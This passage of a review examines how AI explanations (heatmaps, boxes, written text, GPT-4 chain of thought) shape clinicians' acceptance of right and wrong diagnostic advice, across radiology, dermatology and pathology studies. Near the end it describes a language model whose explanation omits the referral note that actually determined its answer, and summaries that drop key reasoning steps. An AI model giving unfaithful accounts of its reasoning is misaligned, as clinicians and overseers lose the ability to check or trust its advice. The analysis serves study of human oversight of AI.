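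The heatmaps raised accuracy by a point or two with either kind of model, so they don't seem to have made the biased models more persuasive, which would have lowered accuracy further. The small gain suggests that many clinicians got little help from them, perhaps because a heatmap on the bones shows only which part of the image the model relied on. The clinician still has to work out that the model is using bone density to estimate the patient's age, and age to predict the diagnosis.

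The experiment compared two kinds of model, which only roughly matches a comparison of correct and incorrect advice. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 will be right about some of them, and the standard model also made mistakes. The results are therefore better evidence about whether clinicians notice an unsound system than about whether they notice a single wrong answer.

A later experiment did separate correct advice from incorrect advice. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes how Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on eight chest X-rays each. The physicians first looked at each X-ray without advice, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The advice came with either a box around the abnormal area or similar X-rays from past patients.

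| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with similar X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference could have been chance. But physicians spent less time on advice that came with a box, and they agreed with it more quickly even when it was wrong. RSNA quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warning radiologists to "stay mindful" of this danger.

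The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Physicians' accuracy was only about 25% when the AI's advice was wrong, but this doesn't directly measure over-reliance, because some physicians may have replaced the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

*Fool Me Once?* included a condition without explanations and also tested written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a saliency map, with a short written explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated on a seven-point scale how factually correct each explanation was.

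Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The effect was largest when the text was mostly true but the AI's conclusion was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

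True statements could mislead a physician reading the pneumonia film. A text might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of one lung and then conclude that the patient has pneumonia. A physician who checks the film will find the haze in the place described, which makes the conclusion more convincing, even though heart failure could have caused the same haze.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. The same image classifier produced the advice in every condition, but they ranked the AI with written explanations highest and the one with saliency maps lowest. On average, they thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate.

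In the experiment, incorrect advice generally came with less accurate explanations, so a careful reader could use the explanation to help judge the advice. (The economic model behind the experiment with 257 medical students assumed instead that explanations seem equally good whether the advice is right or wrong.) When explanations were mostly true for right advice or mostly false for wrong advice, showing both text and a map raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. Text alone did not help even in these cases. The map may have helped by letting participants see which part of the film the text was describing, though the experiment did not test this directly.

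Hospitals shouldn't expect the same gain, because the researchers chose cases so that explanations of every quality appeared about equally often. Participants also took longer when they had explanations to read, spending 43 seconds on an X-ray with both explanations and 36 seconds on one with neither. The paper makes many comparisons between formats, so some of its statistically significant differences may be due to chance.

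### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Language models write much longer explanations than the texts in that experiment. The strongest evidence that these longer explanations help comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist reviewed the same 20 cases, taken from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and typed in a diagnosis for each without a list of options.

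The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI, 24 to see a plain answer from GPT-4, 30 to see a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and 23 to see a chain-of-thought explanation.

| Help given | Accuracy compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | +5.0 points | -1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | -4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

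Chain-of-thought explanations were also 7.2 points better than the plain answer, but the confidence interval is wide (0.3 to 14.2), so the true advantage could be negligible or very large. Adjusting for radiologists' experience and computer skills barely changed the estimate (7.0 points), but the interval then included zero.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Readers can check this conclusion against the paper's figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, "advice" here means the first diagnosis.

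| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with chain of thought and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. By this measure, the reasoning did not help them catch errors. The comparison is imprecise, however, because GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four of the 20 cases in the chain-of-thought format and five in the plain format. A real difference of ten points in either direction could have gone undetected.

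Chain of thought had its largest advantage over the plain answer when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists followed 94.0% of this advice with chain of thought and 81.2% with the plain answer. If they were checking the reasoning, finding a mistake in it should have made them more doubtful. Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

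Their example of the woman with the melanoma shows how a faulty step can accompany a correct diagnosis. One step in GPT-4's reasoning is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description mentions no laboratory result, only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue for diagnosis. A radiologist who noticed this would have had good reason to trust the explanation less, and would have been more likely to reject the correct diagnosis.

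The chain-of-thought group also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. If radiologists were right 90% of the time when the advice was right and 30% when it was wrong, this improvement would raise their accuracy by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points even if nobody read the explanations. That is a little under half of the group's 7.2-point advantage.

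Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a radiologist answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the plain answer. This suggests that the format did more than improve the advice, but it doesn't show that radiologists became better at rejecting errors, because following correct advice more often would produce the same result.

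Second, they looked only at cases where the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation was the same in every format. In those cases, chain of thought had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with it, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI.

This second check is less damaging than it first appears. The percentages fit a subset of only eight cases, and these were easy, so no format could do much better than the others. Spitzer and colleagues also note that the restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all eight cases, so the check can't show whether anyone caught its mistakes.

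Their conclusion is more convincing for the ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong and its explanation faulty, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for chain of thought. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

The wrong answers may also have been easier to accept, since the formats did not fail on the same cases. The first diagnosis on the list was right in only 13 of 20 cases. For the woman with the melanoma, the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which correctly indicates a cancer that has spread but names the wrong kind. The main analysis counted this as wrong because it accepted only fully correct diagnoses, but a near miss like this is much harder to reject than a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient at all.

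Compared with radiologists who saw chain of thought, those who saw a ranked list followed less of the correct advice and more of the incorrect advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists might still be appropriate with a more accurate model, but these results give little reason to think so. A more accurate model would give incorrect advice less often, but it wouldn't give the list any advantage over chain of thought.

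### Is rejecting correct advice the bigger problem?

Chain-of-thought explanations could still be valuable if they mainly help radiologists accept correct advice, because there is good evidence that clinicians reject too much of it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not always improve their performance and that they gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information.

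The radiologists also made the separate mistake of treating the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent. A blurred image may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Radiologists can therefore give the AI too little weight when they disagree with it and be too reassured when they agree.

The clinicians studied by Cabitza and colleagues answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice, so each kind of mistake can be counted. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct clinician, the pooled odds of switching were about 1 to 4.5. When it rightly contradicted a clinician who was wrong, they were about 1 to 2. Roughly, clinicians accepted a third of the AI's good corrections and fewer than a fifth of its bad ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, though they rejected most of both. The paper's text and its results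 table give slightly different pooled values, but both lead to similar fractions.

How often clinicians changed their answer after disagreeing with the AI varied a lot between tasks. Twelve radiologists reading knee MRI scans did so in only 13% of disagreements. Seven orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays did so in 44%, and they accepted most of the AI's good corrections. The groups were small, so the difference may reflect the individuals as much as the task.

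These figures are better evidence of a problem than the 28% score for appropriate reliance that Cabitza and colleagues report. That score depends heavily on changes in confidence. The AI contradicted the clinician's first answer in only 27% of cases, so even a clinician who handled every disagreement perfectly would get at most 27 of the 100 possible points from them.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance. They asked 125 people in ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Every participant reviewed the scans in three sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises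 the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, and this lowered their performance more than following incorrect advice did. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. According to Yesil, the odds of a correct answer were 1.84 times as high with correct annotated advice as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At those odds, a reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

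The odds ratio combines the benefit of the AI's prediction with the benefit of the annotations, and it covers only cases where the advice was correct. It is good evidence that correct, annotated advice helps, but it can't show whether the annotations helped participants spot incorrect advice.

The comparison between the two failures also depends on how often each could occur. The AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on ten. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of the correct advice and follows 40% of the incorrect advice. This reader makes more errors through under-reliance (six) than over-reliance (four), despite being far more likely to err when the AI is wrong.

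A larger example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians are right 70% of the time on their own. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the clinician wrong in 240 cases, and the clinician is right and the AI wrong in 140. Suppose also that clinicians switch to the AI's answer in a third of the 240 cases and a sixth of the 140, close to the rates from Cabitza and colleagues.

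| Measure | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases in which the clinician handled a disagreement wrongly | 160 | 23 |
| Share of such disagreements handled wrongly | 67% | 17% |
| Share of all advice of that kind handled wrongly | 20% of correct advice | 42% of incorrect advice |

Under-reliance is by far the bigger problem on the first two measures, but on the third, over-reliance is about twice as common as under-reliance. The third measure differs because it includes 60 cases in which the clinician and the AI independently made the same mistake. In those cases the AI didn't change the clinician's mind, but the clinician didn't catch its error either.

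Researchers can also make over-reliance or under-reliance look larger by choosing how often the AI is wrong. In the Pakistani trials of flawed advice, half of the recommendations shown to one group of physicians contained planted errors, so those physicians had many chances to over-rely. When an AI is right 80% of the time, physicians have many more chances to under-rely than to over-rely.

In the example, clinicians would have made the 160 errors from rejecting good corrections even without the AI, but the 23 errors from accepting bad corrections happened because of it. Overall, the clinicians' accuracy still rises from 70% to about 76%, so their patients are better off on average. But a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes should pay most attention to the 200 cases in which the AI is wrong. The clinician's final answer is also wrong in 83 of them.

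### Accuracy, difficulty and whether the reader can check

Three differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. One is the AI's accuracy, because an explanation that mainly makes people agree with the AI looks better the more often the AI is right. For example, based on the figures from Prinster and colleagues' experiment, boxes would do better on average than similar X-rays for any AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time.

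Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but the mistakes that remain may be more convincing, since the obvious ones are likely to disappear first. None of these experiments tested how clinicians handle advice from a system that is right 95% or 99% of the time.

Explanations also add little on easy tasks, where readers already do well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the last improvement was not significant. The format also made no significant difference on the easy cases in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The annotations on CT scans helped most when bleeding was hard to see. Clinicians in a 2026 dermatology study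 did best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

Difficulty can't fully account for these results, though. Diagnosing the patients with respiratory failure was fairly hard (accuracy was about 73%), but the heatmaps still did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. It seems to matter more whether the reader can quickly check the explanation against the case, as in the maze experiments.

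An annotation on a CT scan marks where the AI has flagged bleeding, so a radiologist can look there and decide whether the AI is right. Radiologists can check correct warnings and false alarms this way, but not bleeds that the AI misses, which may be why the benefit was largest on scans that did show bleeding.

Some explanations let readers check only part of the advice. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared several ways of explaining how an AI had staged a cancer, or classified its size and spread. One type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions and find mistakes, but did not help them judge the AI's reasoning from the lesions to the stage. Readers most trusted an explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more effort to follow. These findings come from interviews, so they are better evidence of how readers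 experienced the explanations than of how many errors they caught.

Final answers alone can't show whether clinicians checked anything, because a radiologist who accepts a correct diagnosis after studying the scan gives the same answer as one who accepts it without looking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) makes this point about chest X-rays and uses eye tracking to test whether people return to the image. Eye tracking is still only a partial test of supervision, because a person can look at the right place and draw the wrong conclusion.

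An explanation that is easy to check can also be useless if the check would give the same result whether the advice was right or wrong, as with the haze on the pneumonia film. Pointing out an enlarged heart or fluid around both lungs would be more useful because those findings are more common in heart failure than in pneumonia. To help the physician catch a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, the system would have to show evidence against its own answer.

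## Which users are helped by explanations and which are misled?

An AI explanation that points out an enlarged heart helps only users who can tell whether the heart on the film is enlarged. A radiologist can check this in seconds, but a medical student may have to accept it on trust. This suggests that explanations help experts and mislead beginners, and some recent experiments appear to confirm it.

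"Expertise" can mean years of practice, skill at the particular task (measured by unaided accuracy) or knowledge of AI. Researchers also sometimes treat a general tendency to defer to advice as a sign of inexperience. These traits don't always go together. A cardiologist with 30 years of practice may be poor at recognising skin diseases, know little about AI and rarely take anyone's advice.

A trait predicts appropriate reliance only if people with more of it are better at telling right advice from wrong. Some doctors reject more wrong advice only because they reject more advice in general, whether right or wrong.

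### Lay people, physicians and students compared

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of different users. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. The main results quoted in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), match those in the 2025 version.

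Every participant looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions. The 623 lay people decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with advice from an AI that was right about ten of the 12. The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had a harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses for a much wider range of diseases, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

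The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help: the AI's prediction with a confidence score, or that prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, generated the written explanations. Some participants answered alone before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice from the start and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden.

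The table shows how each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, which was about 70% without AI.

| Help given | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | -14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | -15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | -17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | -21.1 points |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, they improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, even though people accept more of its errors.

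Lay people were poor judges of the AI's written explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality still helped more than low-quality heatmaps or similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to doubt the answer.

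The physicians responded differently. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points), although the difference was not statistically significant. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall", and the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of help when the AI was wrong.

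Written explanations had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This could help with supervision, because physicians who recognize when they might be wrong can ask a colleague.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it leads someone to abandon a right answer, and the physicians had few right answers to abandon. If they were as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest, accepting every wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, so they could not have lost 21.1 points as the lay people did.

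It is fairer to compare the share of right answers each group lost. Lay people with written explanations lost about 30% of theirs. If physicians were misled as easily, their accuracy would fall by about 3.5 points. About half the physicians answered before seeing the advice, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, for roughly 190 decisions in total. A fall of 3.5 points would amount to about seven of those decisions, spread over four kinds of help, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

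Accuracy also hides most of the over-reliance in a task this hard. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and the physician first writes "eczema" but then switches to the AI's answer, "pityriasis rosea", which is also wrong. The physician has accepted the AI's error, but their accuracy hasn't changed. Nearly nine in ten unaided answers were wrong, so most over-reliance would replace one wrong answer with another.

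The physicians may also have been sceptical of all advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 80% of cases. They therefore ranked the AI's diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it was right. The right diagnosis was in their top three much more often, so some physicians apparently listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. This caution would protect them from wrong advice even if they couldn't recognise it.

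The medical students provide better evidence because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who got no case right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). In both groups, people with more expertise in skin disease were less likely to be deferential.

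However, a person can be "deferential" by this definition without deferring to the AI. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the AI's advice still has about a 74% chance of getting none right in 2.5 cases, the average number the AI got wrong. For a student who is right 8% of the time (an illustrative figure), the chance is about 81%. That gap is as large as the one the researchers found, although their adjustment for expertise in skin disease may have removed some of this effect. The same problem weakens Zewe's report that the most deferential users performed worst without AI.

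The effect of the order of work is uncertain for similar reasons. Seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most conditions. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and help, with about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

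Still, the result for physicians makes sense. Xu and colleagues think physicians use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one. A physician who reads a fluent explanation before looking closely at the skin uses it more like a lay person does.

### Years of practice

Years of practice, which a hospital can easily look up, seem to be a better guide to how much advice a doctor accepts than to how well the doctor chooses which advice to accept. Küper, Lodde and colleagues, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI gave no explanations and was wrong about five of the 24 lesions.

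| First opinions | Cases | Dermatologist's final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 10% |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 86% |

The dermatologists accepted only 10% of the AI's good corrections, while its wrong advice turned 14% of their right answers into wrong ones. The researchers counted a rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these changes were small. For example, a dermatologist who correctly rated a lesion 65 out of 100 for malignancy and then lowered the rating to 58 counted as misled.

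More experienced dermatologists accepted fewer good corrections from the AI and rejected more bad ones. This difference may have had little to do with skill, since without AI, those with up to five years' experience were right 63.5% of the time and the rest 64.1%. The AI's advice raised both groups' accuracy by about one point, but copying the AI every time would have scored 79%. On this task, experienced dermatologists avoided some errors by relying on their own judgment, but they lost more right answers that way than they saved.

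Pathologists showed a similar pattern in a study that did include explanations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The display also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed examples to explain the AI's reasoning. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely).

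Average reliance was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, so the model predicts that experts with less than five years' practice would score 0.18 higher than those with more than 15. But only two participants had less than five years' practice, and the score doesn't distinguish between ignoring good advice and ignoring bad advice. A ten-second countdown raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about the same effect as having one step less experience.

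With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But some genetic tests depend on whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. Judged by that threshold, 38 of the 560 assisted estimates changed from right to wrong after wrong advice, while 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice. Some of the 38 may have been ordinary variation, since an expert who first estimates 26% might say 24% two weeks later without any help. Rosbach and colleagues couldn't measure this variation because they had no group that repeated the task without AI. Every assisted estimate also came with explanations, so the separate effect of the explanations is unknown.

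Evidence from radiologists gives hospitals less reason to select people by experience. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, cite research in which 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Some improved with the AI and others got worse, and there was no clear predictor of which radiologists did better. Years of practice, specialising in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The AI's accuracy mattered more. However, the radiologists saw no explanations, so the result shows only that experience is a poor guide to who benefits from predictions.

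### Skill at the task

Skill should be a better guide than years of practice to who is helped and who is misled, because a skilled reader notices more of the AI's errors. But skill is easy to measure badly. Suppose every radiologist has a true accuracy of 75% and reads 40 films. Their scores will typically vary by about seven points either way by chance. Those who happen to score 65% will average 75% the next time they are tested. If they use an AI on that second test, it will appear to have raised their accuracy by ten points even if it had no effect.

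In the analysis of the 140 radiologists, the weakest readers seemed to gain the most from AI when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases. When they used different cases, skill no longer significantly predicted the benefit. Any claim that the weakest users gain the most from AI needs to be checked by measuring skill and benefit on different cases.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed eight cases with advice that was always correct. Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing the abnormality. The mark raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, which was statistically significant. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

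The title suggests a clearer difference between the groups than these figures show. Only one of the two gains was significant, but the gains may not differ. The radiologists also did so well without the mark that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the mark seemed to help them too. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment can't show whether the mark would also have made non-radiologists easier to mislead.

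The trial by Teng and colleagues shows how misleading explanations can affect people with almost no skill at the task. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, the 111 medical students had not yet begun their main hospital placements. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw only correct ones and the third saw only misleading ones, which often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion. The table's last column is calculated from each group's reported share of errors.

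| Explanations | Answered correctly | Chose the wrong answer promoted by the misleading version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Correct | 23% | 23% |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% |

Licensing questions usually have about five options, so the students without explanations did little better than guessing. Misleading explanations led students to give the planted wrong answer most of the time. Either kind of explanation also raised students' average confidence, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

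Students scored only 23% with correct explanations, which is puzzling because they followed misleading ones on 64% of questions and should have followed many correct ones too. The misleading explanations may have pointed to an answer more clearly. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that novices can be misled than that correct explanations are useless to them. Khanna and colleagues tested 257 students and found that the less accurate half gained more than average from explanations, but most of the advice in that study was correct.

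These student trials included no experienced doctors, so they can't show how much skill protects users from being misled. The comparison between students and physicians in dermatology is still the most direct evidence, despite its problems. It somewhat supports the idea that skill protects users, but not enough for a hospital to assume that its specialists won't be misled.

### Knowledge of AI and the tendency to defer

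There is little evidence that knowing about AI helps clinicians judge its advice. In the X-ray study where all the advice was correct, doctors who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were somewhat more accurate, but they may just have been more willing to follow the AI. Among the dermatologists, neither an interest in technology nor a feeling of being in control of it predicted trust in the AI or reliance on it. Physicians trained in AI still did worse with flawed advice in the trial described by NEJM Clinician, so training doesn't remove the risk of being misled.

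The tendency to defer is a better predictor of behaviour. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who generally trusted technology also trusted and relied on this AI more. They accepted more good corrections but resisted fewer bad ones. The trait therefore predicts how much advice a doctor will follow, but it doesn't show that the doctor can tell good advice from bad. A hospital might mistake its most trusting doctors for its best supervisors of the AI if the AI is usually right, or for its worst if the hospital tests them mostly on planted errors.

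It is also unclear whether a habit of careful thinking protects doctors from being misled. In the dermatology experiment, the deferential physicians scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. Küper and colleagues used a different questionnaire, on how much people enjoy demanding mental work, and found that it predicted neither trust nor reliance. The dermatology result may be weak evidence about deference, because low skill alone can make a physician count as deferential.

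### Sonographers who got worse

Even within one profession, people can respond to the same explanation in opposite ways. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the new image with parts of the AI's training images, much as a sonographer might say that a fetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks.

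| Help given | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.5 days |
| AI's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The explanations brought no significant improvement on average, but their effect varied widely between participants. Some made larger errors with explanations than with the AI's estimate alone, while others improved. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the AI every time, with and without explanations.

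The researchers tested whether age, clinical experience, opinions about AI or other information they had beforehand predicted these differences, and none of it did. With ten people, they could have detected only very strong predictors, so a larger study might still find one. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in estimating it by eye.

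After the final stage, participants who said the explanations had helped them were generally the ones who had improved (a strong correlation of about 0.74). This suggests that the sonographers had some sense of whether the explanations were useful to them, but doctors in the chest X-ray experiment *Fool Me Once?* misjudged which explanations helped them. A hospital could let clinicians switch explanations off, but it would need evidence from more than ten people before trusting their choices.

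### What tailoring would require

Given these differences, giving every user the same explanation seems unwise. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends matching explanations to the user's role. An endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need evidence they can trace in the tissue. A patient needs a plain account of what the result means and how certain it is. Designers can match explanations to roles without knowing anything about the individual user, since the roles involve different decisions.

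Tailoring explanations to individual clinicians is much harder. Because no trait reliably predicts who will be misled, a hospital would have to measure each person's responses directly. Suppose it tests a physician on 50 cases of wrong advice with explanations and 50 without, and the physician follows about 30% of the advice. The margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be about 18 percentage points, so the hospital would detect only a large effect. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the physician would have to see about 1,000 ordinary cases to encounter those 100 errors. A special test with planted errors would be quicker, but the physician might behave more cautiously in it. The hospital would also have to repeat the test with correct advice.

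Tailoring explanations to groups, such as students and specialists, requires fewer cases per person than tailoring them to individuals, but it requires large experiments. To detect a difference in an explanation's effect between two equally large groups, researchers need about four times as many participants as they need to detect an average effect of the same size. Most of the studies above are too small for this. Researchers would also need to give both groups the same task, with enough wrong advice to compare how often each group follows it.

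A more practical option is to adjust the explanation according to whether the clinician and the AI agree. Xu and colleagues suggest a short explanation for routine cases and more evidence, such as similar images or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. For the pneumonia film, the system would show only a short explanation if the physician had also suspected pneumonia. If the physician had written "heart failure", it would show the findings for and against each diagnosis. This avoids classifying the physician as an expert or a novice, but the physician has to record a diagnosis first. It also doesn't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. Zewe describes a variation that might help then, in which the user gives a diagnosis and the AI suggests other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues' experiment did not test either design.

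Few of these experiments included nurses, who are often the first to see an alert that a patient is deteriorating. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment included nurse practitioners but gave them a diagnostic task. A ward nurse usually has a different decision to make, such as whether to call a doctor at night, and may find it harder than a physician to dismiss an alert. Results from radiologists can't show which explanation would help with that decision.

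A similar gap exists for staff who use AI to do work that once required a specialist. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review of scans done at or near the bedside, covered 20 studies. Only two gave users an explanation. One showed radiologists heatmaps, and the other showed health workers boxes with confidence scores. None of the 20 tested whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them. Health workers without specialist training may depend especially heavily on the AI, because they often have no specialist nearby to ask when it seems wrong.

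## Does a written explanation report how the model reached its answer?

A health worker with no specialist nearby can ask a language model for its reasons and get a reply in fluent clinical prose. Developers of concept bottleneck models usually need many expert labels before their models can use clinical terms such as "pleural effusion" in an explanation. Language models use these terms by default, so clinical wording no longer shows that an explanation is related to how the system reached its answer.

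Suppose the physician with the pneumonia film sends it to a language model that can read images, along with a referral note reading "suspected pneumonia". The model answers "pneumonia" and points out a hazy area at the base of one lung, which fits an infection. Had the note read "suspected heart failure", it would have answered "heart failure" and explained that the same haze fits fluid. The note determined the answer, but neither explanation mentions it.

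Both explanations are plausible, meaning that a reader would find them convincing, but they aren't faithful, because they don't report what produced the answer. Every detail in them could be true, so the physician can't discover the problem by checking the film. It shows up only when someone runs the model again with a different note. The example is realistic, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues GPT-4 was far more likely to list the physician's own diagnoses when it had received them.

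### Explaining its own answer or another model's

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. Only reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it. But the model also does much calculation that never appears as text, so a clinician who reads its reasoning may be reading part of the cause of the answer without knowing how large a part.

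Clinicians often don't see the model's reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products show only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a status label such as "analysing". A summary can leave out a step that was important to the answer.

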